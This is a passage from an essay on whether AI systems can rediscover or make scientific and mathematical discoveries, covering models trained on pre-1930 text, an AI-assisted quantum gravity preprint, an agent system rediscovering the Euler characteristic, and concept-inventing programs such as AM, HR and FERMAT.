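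Larger models trained only on text from before a cut-off date exist, but their makers built them mainly to study history and language. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on British and American text from 1700 to 1913. In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie, which was trained on text up to the end of 1930 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). That text includes fifteen years of writing about general relativity, so researchers can't use Talkie for Hassabis's test.

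Luo and colleagues gave several of these models the same exams. The fifth column of the table shows results on easy multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing gets roughly a quarter right. The last column shows how many historical events from before the model's cut-off it could date and describe once it had been trained to answer questions.

| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Text ends | School science | Events recalled |
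|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 4 billion | mostly modern | 2025 | 77.4% | not tested |

### Leaks, hints and a shortage of old text

A model that fails to answer school science questions will not derive the field equations, and more old text to train on is hard to find. Some of the gap between TypewriterLM and the modern Qwen3-4B comes from writing style. When Luo and colleagues rewrote another test in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%, which narrowed the gap from 30 points to 14.

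The kind of text is also a problem. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, and nearly all the rest is books from Harvard's library. All of it is in English, but Einstein wrote in German, and the main account of the geometry that Grossmann found for him was in French. A model trained only on this collection would lack several of the sources Einstein had. According to *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford planned a much larger model, comparable to GPT-3 of 2020. That model would still be far weaker than the systems that solved open mathematical problems in 2026.

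Later text can also leak into the training data. Luo and colleagues traced a TypewriterLM answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a periodical that began before 1913. The library's catalogue dated the whole periodical by its first year, so later volumes passed the filter. Talkie could name the US president of 1936. Hla acknowledges in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, on Hugging Face, that the standard GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900, and he trained a stricter version.

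Measured leakage is small. No model in Luo and colleagues' comparison could date and describe more than about 0.1% of the events after its cut-off. But weak models recall little of anything, so such a test can miss leaked text that a stronger model would use. For general relativity, one later encyclopaedia article on curved space could spoil the result. Telling a modern model to ignore what came later doesn't reliably remove that knowledge either, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

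Old text also has the opposite defect, because people write most about a period after it is over. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese text with a cut-off at 1840. Its knowledge of events starts to decline before that date, partly because the court chronicles in its training text stop at 1820. A model with a 1911 cut-off would probably be weakest on the physics of the few years before it, which Einstein needed most.

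Hla's prompts also give the model help that physicists lacked. Hla tells it which observations matter and that its physics fails to explain them, but physicists in 1900 had hundreds of unexplained results, most of which had nothing to do with quantum theory. For general relativity, asking whether gravity and acceleration might be the same thing would give away the step Einstein took in 1907. Asking for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity would be fair, since other physicists were already looking for one, but it would still give the model its target.

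Researchers can avoid old text by testing AI in an invented world. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, tests AI agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules. Its researchers found that when agents could see logs of earlier attempts, some tried to read them instead of rediscovering the rules. Answers can therefore leak in this approach too, though such leaks are easier to prevent. A harder problem is that the designers have already expressed the rules in concepts they know.

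### Do language models lack a "jump"?

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, doesn't think a better library would be enough. He takes the word "jump" from a letter in which Einstein drew an arc from experience up to the axioms of a theory, with logical deductions leading down from them. Zahavy's argument uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a rule in many cases, deduction draws consequences from a rule, and abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising.

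Zahavy argues that general relativity can't have come from induction, because the errors in Newton's theory were too small to suggest a new one, or from deduction, because Einstein lacked the new premises he would have needed. He concludes that it came from abduction, which for Einstein meant imagining what a person in a falling or accelerating box would feel. Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of this step because they have only text and no such sensations. He thinks a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915. To help AI arrive at such assumptions, he proposes world models, which are systems that simulate physical surroundings and let an agent act in them.

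The first half of the argument is persuasive, and the case of Copernicus supports it. But small errors do not mean an absence of data. Physicists had known for centuries that all bodies fall alike, and the equivalence principle turned this coincidence into an expected result. A system that looked for unexplained coincidences rather than errors would have had a reason to start there. Zahavy replies to a similar point that developing the theory made things more complicated before it made them simpler. That is true of the years after 1912, but the 1907 idea was a simplification from the start.

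The second half of the argument is weaker. Einstein may well have needed to imagine falling, but this doesn't show that everyone must. The calculation with *x* − ½*gt*² involves no sensations, and the new step was to apply its result to light and clocks. A world model trained on the physics of 1907 would show a person floating in a falling lift, but it could not show whether gravity bends light, because nobody had observed this, so the agent would still have to propose that it does.

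Zahavy also ran no experiment. He relies partly on studies in which older models struggled with arithmetic, and on Vafa and colleagues' network, which predicted orbits without finding Newton's law. These failures don't establish that success is impossible. He also says that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must guess a hidden rule from two to five examples, requires an abductive leap. If so, a model that solves them can make at least small leaps. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, test abduction more directly by asking whether models can infer hidden hypotheses that explain observed behaviour. Their title suggests that the models fell short, but training may narrow the gap.

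Zahavy suggests that current systems could find a faulty constraint by trying different subsets of the axioms. The 1913 mistake shows that this works only if the fault is among the axioms listed. A program asked whether the Ricci tensor permits flat space around the Sun would correctly have answered no, which would have reinforced the mistake. If asked to find all the weak, steady solutions and how slow bodies move in them, it would have exposed the mistake, probably within minutes. But a person or machine would still have had to think of that second question.

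### A candidate theory of quantum gravity, November 2026

Testing a model on a problem whose answer isn't known yet avoids all the difficulties with old text. In September 2025 Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain its reasoning would count as generally intelligent. Deutsch said he thought it would, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. A theory of quantum gravity would make general relativity consistent with quantum mechanics, and physicists have sought one for about a century.

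On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) lists it among the year's results with AI and says Chandrasekaran developed it over months of close work with GPT-6 Astra. Chandrasekaran is the paper's only author and gives Stanford University as his affiliation. He also works at OpenAI, which supplied the computing for about 400 million tokens.

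The usual way to quantize gravity is to fix a background spacetime and treat gravity as small ripples on it. At high energies, the calculations give infinities that physicists can't remove. According to Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica*, Chandrasekaran starts instead with two events, one after the other. Light spreading from the first and light converging on the second enclose a region called a causal diamond. He first solves Einstein's equations on its boundary without quantum mechanics, using the progress of the light rays as a clock, and then quantizes the remaining independent quantities.

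He reports a finite result for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the supposed quanta of gravity, where the usual expansion gives an infinite one. He also recovers Einstein's equations at low energies and the known formula for the entropy of a black hole, which is a quarter of its surface area in suitable units. A further correction to the entropy matches one that the physicist Ashoke Sen had derived by another method, according to RBC-Ukraine's *400 млн токенів GPT-6*.

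Chandrasekaran credits GPT-6 Astra with help on calculations and proofs. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) also reports his October talk about another project, on what happens to information that falls into a black hole. He said there that the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while AI agents calculate, explore alternatives and check arguments. If he divided the work on quantum gravity the same way, the new premises were his and the machine did the kind of work that occupied Einstein from 1913 to 1915. His account is the only evidence for this, and as an OpenAI employee he has an interest in how people see the model.

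The first responses were mostly hostile. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* collects several. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, wrote that the work doesn't come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. He had also asked Claude to review the preprint, and it listed more than ten faults. Xataka points out that Oppenheim supports a rival theory. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, dismissed the preprint as worthless and a publicity stunt. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer objected that it contains no testable hypothesis and overlaps with earlier proposals. The preprint does cite several papers from 2024 to 2026 on quantizing gravity on surfaces formed by light rays, so at least this part of it was not new.

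*ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) contains a more specific objection. In general relativity, physical laws must not depend on the choice of coordinates. Chandrasekaran makes this an axiom of his quantum theory but, according to a critic, doesn't prove that any consistent theory satisfies all his axioms. If none does, we can't learn anything about gravity from results derived from them. The preprint also covers only spacetime without matter, and one step in its argument that the diamond has quantum states is, by its own account, heuristic.

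The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri, by contrast, noted that the preprint contains work that would once have taken years and now takes perhaps a few months. He could be right even if the theory fails. His point is the best reason to think AI helped, because a physicist who can work out the consequences of a premise in months can try more premises in a career.

However, neither working out the consequences nor a Lean proof would show whether the premises are right. So far, the only evidence for Chandrasekaran's theory is that it agrees with formulas physicists already accepted. Einstein's 1913 draft also agreed with Newton's law, but it was wrong, and Mercury's orbit counted against it. Chandrasekaran's theory doesn't yet predict anything measurable, so its verification delay could be very long.

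## The Euler characteristic found again by a system of AI agents

Unlike Chandrasekaran's theory of gravity, homology is well established. Mathematicians have used this algebraic way of counting the holes in a shape for more than a century, so researchers who want a machine to rediscover it know what result to look for. That knowledge also makes it easy to build parts of the answer into the experiment.

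### A formula and the meaning of "polyhedron"

A cube has 8 vertices (corners), 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that *V* − *E* + *F*, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces, also equals 2 for prisms, pyramids and the other polyhedra (solids with flat faces) that he tried. Mathematicians now call this sum the Euler characteristic.

People had to know what to count before they could find Euler's formula by counting. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, credits Euler with inventing the concept of an edge of a solid, for which he needed a new Latin term because the old one meant the side of a polygon. René Descartes had come very close to the formula in about 1639. He knew that the faces of a polyhedron have 2*F* + 2*V* − 4 angles in total, and that this is twice the number of edges. Together these facts give Euler's formula, but Descartes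 never combined them. Lakatos thinks this was because Descartes still thought in terms of angles and faces.

Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof in 1811. He imagined the polyhedron as hollow and made of rubber, then cut out one face and stretched the rest flat, so that *V* − *E* + *F* should now be 1. He drew diagonals until every face was a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the sum unchanged. He then removed the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a vertex, so the sum again stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

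Many mathematicians thought this settled the matter, but Simon Lhuilier soon published exceptions. A friend's mineral collection, in which some crystals had other crystals inside them, led him to consider a cube with a cube-shaped cavity, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. He also considered a picture frame. If lines divide its front and back at the corners, as the joints do in a wooden frame, it has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, and the sum is 0. Without those lines, the front and back are each a single ring-shaped face, and the sum is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. Whether the frame breaks the formula therefore depends on whether a ring counts as a face. In 1832 Johann Hessel added two more exceptions, two tetrahedra (pyramids with four triangular faces) joined along an edge and two joined at a corner. The sum is 3 for both.

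Some mathematicians defended the formula by narrowing the definition of a polyhedron, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. August Möbius required exactly two faces to meet at every edge, which excluded the tetrahedra joined along an edge. Ernest de Jonquières argued in 1890 that the cube with a cavity was two polyhedra, since a point can't move from the outer surface to the inner one. To exclude the frame, he added a condition about how planes cut the solid, but Lakatos notes that it also excludes some polyhedra without holes. Richard Baltzer suggested reserving the word "polyhedron" for solids that satisfy the formula, which would have made it true by definition.

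Lakatos tells this history as a conversation in an imaginary classroom, with the real mathematicians in the footnotes. The teacher objects that monster-barring can remove any counterexample, but only by redefining words as the need arises. It is more useful to ask which step of the proof fails. The frame breaks Cauchy's first step, because it won't lie flat after losing one face. The proof fails for polyhedra in general, but it suggests that what matters is whether the surface can be stretched into a sphere. Currie (1979) describes Lakatos's central thesis about mathematics as the idea that proofs can help people improve their guesses as well as establish results.

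### A second way to compute the same number

In 1895 Henri Poincaré showed that the sum depends only on how a surface is connected, and related it to a different set of numbers. The modern version of his idea starts by cutting the surface into triangles. On a sphere, every loop of edges bounds a patch of the surface. On the frame, a loop around the opening doesn't bound a patch, and neither does a loop around one of the wooden bars. Homology counts the independent loops that don't bound a patch.

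This requires only two matrices, or tables of numbers. The first has a row for each vertex and a column for each edge, with −1 where the edge starts and 1 where it ends. The second has a row for each edge and a column for each triangle, with 1 or −1 where the edge borders the triangle, depending on direction. The rank of a matrix (*r*) is its number of independent columns, and its nullity (*n*) is the number of independent ways to combine columns so that they cancel to zero. Rank and nullity add up to the number of columns (the rank–nullity theorem).

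Edges that cancel in the first matrix leave no loose ends, so they form loops, and *n*₁ counts the independent ones. The rank of the second matrix, *r*₂, counts the independent loops that bound patches. This gives three Betti numbers:

*b*₀ = *V* − *r*₁, the number of separate pieces

*b*₁ = *n*₁ − *r*₂, the number of independent loops that don't bound a patch

*b*₂ = *n*₂, the number of independent closed surfaces that enclose a space

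A hollow tetrahedron has 4 vertices, 6 edges and 4 triangles. Both matrices have rank 3, so *n*₁ = 6 − 3 = 3 and *n*₂ = 4 − 3 = 1. The Betti numbers are therefore 4 − 3 = 1, 3 − 3 = 0 and 1, and 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, the same as 4 − 6 + 4. The match holds for the exceptions too, once their faces are cut into triangles:

| Shape | *V* − *E* + *F* | *b*₀, *b*₁, *b*₂ | *b*₀ − *b*₁ + *b*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
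| Hollow tetrahedron | 4 − 6 + 4 = 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| Picture frame | 16 − 48 + 32 = 0 | 1, 2, 1 | 0 |
| Cube with a cavity | 16 − 36 + 24 = 4 | 2, 0, 2 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | 1, 0, 2 | 3 |

The two sums always agree, because *E* = *r*₁ + *n*₁ and *F* = *r*₂ + *n*₂:

*b*₀ − *b*₁ + *b*₂ = (*V* − *r*₁) − (*n*₁ − *r*₂) + *n*₂ = *V* − *E* + *F*

The algebra takes one line, so nearly all the difficulty was in finding the definitions. They gave mathematicians an explanation of why the sum stays the same. The numbers of vertices, edges and triangles change whenever someone draws the triangles differently, but the Betti numbers don't, so the sum can't either. With the new definition, mathematicians can also work out the value for each exception. The frame gives 0 because it has two loops that don't bound a patch, and mathematicians don't need to exclude it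 from the polyhedra.

Homology soon led to new questions. *Analogy and invention* (Bartocci, 2017) discusses two of Poincaré's examples. One showed that Betti numbers can't tell all three-dimensional spaces apart. The other, a space he constructed that has the same homology as a sphere but isn't one, led him to the Poincaré conjecture.

### Two competing agents and a prover

The mathematician Michael Harris (2024) complained in *Is AlphaGeometry a dead end?* that Google DeepMind had given AlphaGeometry, its program for olympiad geometry problems, a list of standard constructions. He suggested giving a successor only the axioms of geometry and waiting to see whether it rediscovered the Euler characteristic. He would begin to be impressed if it did so "entirely without prompting", and more than mildly impressed if it discovered the concept of a hole.

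In March 2026, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues reported an experiment very close to this challenge in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*. They say they came across the challenge only while writing up their results. Their system had to express both definitions of the Euler characteristic and relate them meaningfully. It worked from data about surfaces, and its prover could use only linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices.

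The agents in this system are small programs that choose settings and learn from rewards, not language models. The whole experiment ran on an ordinary laptop. The conjecturing agent controls several symbolic regressions, the kind of formula search that Lemos and colleagues used to find Newton's law. Each one looks for an equation that fits part of the data. A final regression joins these equations with "and", "not" and "implies" into a statement such as "if this equation holds, then that one does not". The agent decides how many equations to look for and which symbols and combinations to favour.

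The skeptical agent controls how much weight each surface gets, and so which surfaces the regressions use. The idea comes from the history of the formula, in which Euler considered only sphere-like polyhedra and the frame turned up later as an exception. A pattern that holds for only some surfaces is easier to find when the others are excluded.

A program then translates each statement into Lean and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds and the statement passes a few checks against trivial results, the episode ends. Otherwise the agents continue for up to fifty steps. A statement that ends the episode gives the conjecturing agent its largest reward and the skeptical agent an equally large penalty. The conjecturing agent also gets a small reward for longer statements. Neither agent gets a reward for producing the Euler characteristic or a Betti number.

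The surfaces were random triangulations of spheres, tori (ring-shaped surfaces like the frame's) and Klein bottles, which are closed surfaces without separate inner and outer sides. Some collections also contained several separate surfaces counted as one. Aggarwal and colleagues used 50 to 200 surfaces of each type. For each surface, the regressions received the height, width, rank and nullity of each of its two matrices. They could combine these eight numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and equality.

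### Statements found, and the effect of removing parts

Aggarwal and colleagues compared the full system with versions that each lacked one part. The table gives their results for spheres and tori over fifteen episodes. The last column shows the share of proven statements that contained either concept.

| Version | Statements | With *V* − *E* + *F* | With *b*₁ | Proven statements with either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
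| Full system | 410 | 2.47% | 5.67% | 12.72% |
| Random noise added to the proof score | 750 | 1.15% | 1.99% | 7.84% |
| No reward for proofs | 750 | 2.44% | 3.24% | 7.02% |
| No skeptical agent | 389 | 2.39% | 4.63% | 5.90% |
| Formula search without learning | 750 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On these data, only the full system completed the task. The last column is the best evidence that both the skeptical agent and the reward for proofs help. The 95% interval for the full system runs from 9.83% to 16.83%, while the intervals for the versions missing either part stay below 9%. But for *V* − *E* + *F* alone, removing either part made almost no difference. The intervals come from resampling the fifteen episodes, so they don't show how much the results would vary if someone trained the agents again.

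The full system also succeeded on a harder collection that included separate surfaces. There it produced a statement that amounts to saying that if *V* − *E* + *F* = *b*₂, then *b*₀ = *b*₁. For example, a sphere and a torus side by side have all three Betti numbers equal to 2, and *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 + 0 = 2. The statement follows from the general identity and relates the two definitions in a way that nobody had asked for.

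The other three successes that Aggarwal and colleagues print are weaker. Two of them conclude only that *V* − *E* + *F* is not 0 if a connected surface has *b*₂ = 1 and *b*₁ = 0, whereas Euler's formula gives the value as 2. The third reaches the same conclusion under a condition that none of the spheres, tori or Klein bottles in the data satisfies. Another statement concludes that *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, but it assumes that *b*₁ is both 0 and 2, a contradiction from which any conclusion would follow.

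None of the printed statements is the general identity between the two sums. The checks against trivial results may be part of the reason, because they discourage formulas that hold for all the data. The checks presumably apply to the equations from which the system builds its statements, not to whole statements, since the successful statements are also true of every surface. The general identity is an equation that holds for all the data, so the checks would also have discouraged the system from stating Poincaré's result.

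### What the data and the tools gave away

Memorized mathematics was a serious problem for the cut-off models, but it is not one here. Aggarwal and colleagues got similar results with a prover that uses a language model and one that follows a prewritten proof. With the prewritten proof, no part of the system had been trained on text about homology. The conjecturing agent also has no access to the Lean version of its statements and receives only a score.

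The help came from the numbers instead. Once someone has turned a surface into two matrices and computed their ranks and nullities, *b*₁ is one of these numbers minus another. Setting two of the eight numbers equal gives 28 possible equations, and one of them, *n*₁ = *r*₂, means that *b*₁ = 0. A program that listed the shortest possible equations would reach it almost immediately. Formula search without learning probably failed more because of how it ranked formulas than because the concepts are hard to find. It scored formulas on spheres and tori together, and *b*₁ = 0 is true only of the spheres. Aggarwal and colleagues, however, take the failure as strong evidence that the concepts are hard to find.

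The choice of surfaces also helped the system. A program can't find a use for a number that never changes, so Aggarwal and colleagues had to choose surfaces whose Betti numbers differ. Adding Klein bottles to the spheres and tori made the system produce Betti numbers much more often. They think this is because a Klein bottle has *b*₂ = 0 while *b*₀ stays at 1. Lhuilier had to think of the frame himself, but the agents received tori from the start, and the skeptical agent only had to direct attention to them. Every item was also already a closed surface cut into triangles, which settled the long argument over what counts as a polyhedron or a face before the experiment began, and the system could not reopen it.

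Allowing only linear algebra in proofs narrowed the search further. The general identity follows from the rank–nullity theorem, which the prover had as a premise. For spheres and tori, the prover's premises also included *b*₀ = 1 and *b*₂ = 1, although these could affect the agents only through the score. A program that searches for long, provable statements about eight ranks and dimensions will fairly often come close to the Euler characteristic. This was not guaranteed, though, since about seven in eight of the full system's proven statements contained neither concept.

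The same restriction also made a valuable statement look like a failure. On a collection of spheres, tori and combinations of them, the system proposed that *b*₀ = *b*₂. This is true of every surface in the collection and is a case of Poincaré duality, an important theorem of topology. The prover rejected it because linear algebra alone can't prove it. A sphere together with a separate point has *b*₀ = 2 and *b*₂ = 1, so a proof has to use the fact that the data contain only closed surfaces. The pattern would have justified learning more topology, but the system's score didn't reward it for continuing.

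The full system used *b*₁ more often than *V* − *E* + *F*. Aggarwal and colleagues see a parallel with history, because mathematicians developed homology through attempts at proof. A simpler explanation is that *b*₁ takes two of the eight numbers to write and *V* − *E* + *F* takes three. Even the version without a reward for proofs used *b*₁ more often. Rewarding proofs did widen the gap, so the parallel may be partly right, but a yes or no from a prover is much less informative than what Lakatos describes. Someone who sees Cauchy's proof fail for the frame learns which step failed and can form a concept from that step, while the conjecturing agent learns only that its statement had no proof.

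The system also can't name *b*₁ and reuse it as a single symbol. Fang and colleagues' program could do this with mass, and so can AM, HR and FERMAT, which are programs that invent mathematical definitions. Aggarwal and colleagues recognized the Betti numbers in the system's formulas, sometimes only after substituting the premises, and selected the notable statements from the hundreds it produced. The system never had a notion of a loop that doesn't bound a patch, so it found some of the arithmetic of homology but not the concept of a hole that Harris had in mind.

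Aggarwal and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They acknowledge that representing surfaces by this kind of algebra was a breakthrough and that their experiment may not fully control for it. They also think that matrices with standard functions applied to them are the most natural way to present the problem today, that statistical methods need many examples, and that important ideas often seem obvious in hindsight. They claim a rediscovery of homology only "within certain limits", though in the abstract for a talk with the same title, Aggarwal (2025) said without qualification that the system could discover and use the concept. But they also write in the paper that the result "essentially fulfils" Harris's challenge, which is too generous, since Harris wanted a machine to start from axioms and make its own constructions.

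Their better reply is that the comparisons between versions are still valid, because every version received the same surfaces and the same eight numbers. The hints therefore can't explain why the full system did best. This supports their main claim, that conjecturing, changing what one looks at and attempting proofs work better together than separately. It doesn't support the claim that the system rediscovered the Euler characteristic, because the hints could still explain why any version succeeded at all.

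The researchers hope to use a similar system in new research, perhaps with a richer measure than whether a proof exists. The version with a noisy score is the closest they came to testing this, and its use of *b*₁ fell from 5.67% to 1.99%. In a field with unsettled definitions, researchers would have no complete set of premises to give the prover, and they would have to decide what to measure without knowing the answer.

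## Programs that invent definitions and judge which are interesting

Programs for automatic theory formation can name a new concept and build on it. The agents in the polyhedron experiment could not do this, although they could write down a Betti number. Researchers give such a program a few concepts and some rules for making new ones, and it produces definitions and conjectures until they stop it. Producing these is easy, but since the 1970s it has been hard to get programs to choose which ones to develop.

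### From divisors to refactorable numbers

These programs repeat a short cycle. A production rule turns one or two existing concepts into a new one. The program computes which numbers fit the new definition, compares them with the examples of its other concepts, and states any pattern it finds as a conjecture. It then looks for a proof or a counterexample. Finally, it scores its concepts to decide which to use in the next cycle.

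Suppose a program starts with only the multiplication of positive whole numbers, expressed as the relation *x* × *z* = *y*. Applying four production rules produces a concept that the computer scientist Simon Colton's program HR invented in the late 1990s. The rule names used here come from FERMAT, a newer program of the same kind described in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025).

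| Rule | What it does | New concept |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | asks whether any *z* works | *x* divides *y* |
| Size | counts the values of *x* that work | τ(*y*), the number of divisors of *y* |
| Compose | puts τ(*n*) in the place of *x* | τ(*n*) divides *y* |
| Match | makes *y* and *n* the same number | τ(*n*) divides *n* |

The number 8 fits the last definition because it has four divisors (1, 2, 4 and 8) and 4 divides 8. The number 10 also has four divisors, but it doesn't fit because 4 doesn't divide 10. Colton called the numbers that fit refactorable. The first nine are 1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24, 36 and 40.

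The only odd numbers among these are 1 and 9, and both are squares, so a program that also has the concepts "odd" and "square" can conjecture that every odd refactorable number is a square. The conjecture is true. The divisors of *n* come in pairs, *d* and *n*/*d*, unless *d* = *n*/*d*, so only squares have an odd number of divisors. If *n* is odd, all its divisors are odd. If *n* is also refactorable, τ(*n*) is one of those divisors, so τ(*n*) is odd and *n* is a square.

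The same rules also lead to dead ends. If the program uses "equals" instead of "divides" in the third step, it defines the numbers that equal their number of divisors. Only 1 and 2 fit, because when *n* is larger than 2, *n* − 1 does not divide *n*, so *n* has at most *n* − 1 divisors. This definition is as short as the other definition but gives the program almost nothing to work with. Nine such rules and dozens of concepts allow thousands of possible next steps, and most of them are dead ends like this one.

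### AM, Eurisko and HR

Douglas Lenat's AM (1976) was the first well-known program to try to invent definitions and judge which were interesting. It started with concepts about sets and lists, and used 243 heuristics (rules of thumb), such as looking at extreme cases, to choose what to do next. It reached numbers, multiplication, primes and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

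In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna questioned how much of this AM had done itself. They argued that Lenat's written account did not match the program, and that some important steps seemed to depend on rules written specially for them. Lenat also watched AM run, and could name concepts he recognized and steer the program towards them. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a methodological failure despite its interesting behaviour, because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed.

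Lenat came to think that much of AM's success came from its programming language. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language built around lists, and made new concepts by changing these programs slightly. For example, a Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first elements and then doing the same with the rest. Without the comparison of first elements, it tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. AM's method would have failed in a language where most small changes produce nonsense. Lenat and Brown add in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM apparently stopped making progress because it could not find new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. If heuristics are "compiled hindsight", as Lenat calls them in *The Nature of Heuristics*, a program that has just reached a new field lacks the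 experience to form them.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could change its heuristics as well as its concepts. According to the journalist George Johnson, it won a 1981 national tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships, with some help from Lenat. In *EURISKO*, Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win. But in *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) noted that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed AM.

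Colton developed HR with Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh, replacing most of AM's heuristics with a few general production rules and some simple measures of interest. Tsoukalas and colleagues rebuilt five of these measures to compare with their own. Comprehensibility is one divided by the number of steps used to make a concept, so refactorable numbers score 1/4 when the program starts from multiplication. Applicability is the share of known cases that fit the concept, so refactorable numbers score 4/10 on the numbers from 1 to 10. Parsimony is higher for concepts with fewer variables. Productivity measures how often the program has used a concept to make others, and novelty compares how a concept sorts the known cases with how other concepts do.

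Nobody told HR to look for refactorable numbers, and they were missing from the standard encyclopedia of number sequences. However, people had provided the production rules, and Colton picked out this concept and developed its theory. Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had already defined the same numbers in 1990, calling them tau numbers. This is good evidence that HR could produce a definition that mathematicians find worth studying. But refactorable numbers have led to only a few further papers and are little used elsewhere in mathematics.

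### FERMAT learns a measure of interest

Lenat and Colton wrote their measures of interest by hand. Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted a program to learn one, so they turned theory formation into a reinforcement-learning problem. In their system, FERMAT, a state is a graph of all the definitions, conjectures and theorems found so far, with links showing which ones the program used to make which others. An action applies one of nine rules for making definitions or four for making conjectures, or tries to prove or disprove a conjecture. In number theory, FERMAT uses Z3, an automatic prover, to try to prove or disprove conjectures, with a limit of two seconds.

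The program earns one point for each item it produces from a list of known mathematics. For number theory, Tsoukalas and colleagues listed 180 concepts, theorems and conjectures from an introductory textbook and famous open problems. They made a second list of 67 items about a finite field with 27 elements, a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

These points are too rare to guide each step, so FERMAT also uses an interestingness measure, a short Python program that scores every item in the graph. FERMAT draws a few definitions at random, favouring those with high scores, and lists the actions it could take with them. It tries out some of these actions, scores the results and draws one action to carry out, again favouring high scores.

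Tsoukalas and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find a good measure of interestingness. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, receives some of the best measures so far and is prompted for a better one. Each new measure then guides FERMAT through 16 one-minute runs, and the average number of points determines whether the measure is used as an example for later ones. The search continues for 64 rounds. This procedure follows FunSearch, an existing method. In the researchers' own version, EvoAbstract, a language model also picks out useful pieces of the best measures every eight rounds and stores them for reuse.

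The runs used three starting points. The first had only zero, equality and the successor function, which adds one. The second had zero, one, two, equality, addition, multiplication, divisibility and "less than or equal to". The third had zero, one and generators of the finite field. The table shows the average number of listed items found per run.

| Measure of interest | Zero and successor | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
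|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| HR's five measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 attempts | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best attempt | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Learning helped a lot with basic arithmetic and the finite field. It found only about two more items than comprehensibility, which only counts steps, when starting from zero and successor. The figures for the two evolutionary methods are averages over four searches, each represented by its best measure, so the fairest comparison is with GPT-4o's best attempt. There is no good evidence that storing useful pieces helped. EvoAbstract did better than FunSearch only on basic arithmetic, where its four searches varied so much (a standard deviation of 10.5)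 that the difference means little. It also tended to improve early and then stop, because the language model kept reusing the stored pieces.

Starting from zero and successor, FERMAT defined addition as repeated succession, multiplication as repeated addition, and then divisibility and the number of divisors. This is halfway to the refactorable numbers, from a more basic starting point. Given basic arithmetic, it also reached powers and primes, but by the time it had defined primes, its graph was so crowded that it rarely did anything useful with them. It also found few of the listed conjectures. In the finite field, for example, it defined adding an element to itself three times but didn't conjecture that the result is always zero.

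Even the best scores cover a small part of the lists. The 23.98 items are about 13% of 180, and the list repeats some concepts because FERMAT can reach them in more than one way, such as "even" as "divisible by two" and as "twice some number". A run lasts only a minute, though, and more computing might raise the scores.

FERMAT doesn't see the list of textbook concepts while it runs, but the search keeps the measures of interestingness that lead it to those concepts, so people indirectly gave the system its target. People also supplied the production rules, and Tsoukalas and colleagues describe getting a program to make its own as an open problem. The search found a measure that steers a program towards the concepts in one textbook. That measure may also favour good concepts that no textbook contains, but a score based on rediscovery can't test this.

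### Successors in 2026 and ten criteria

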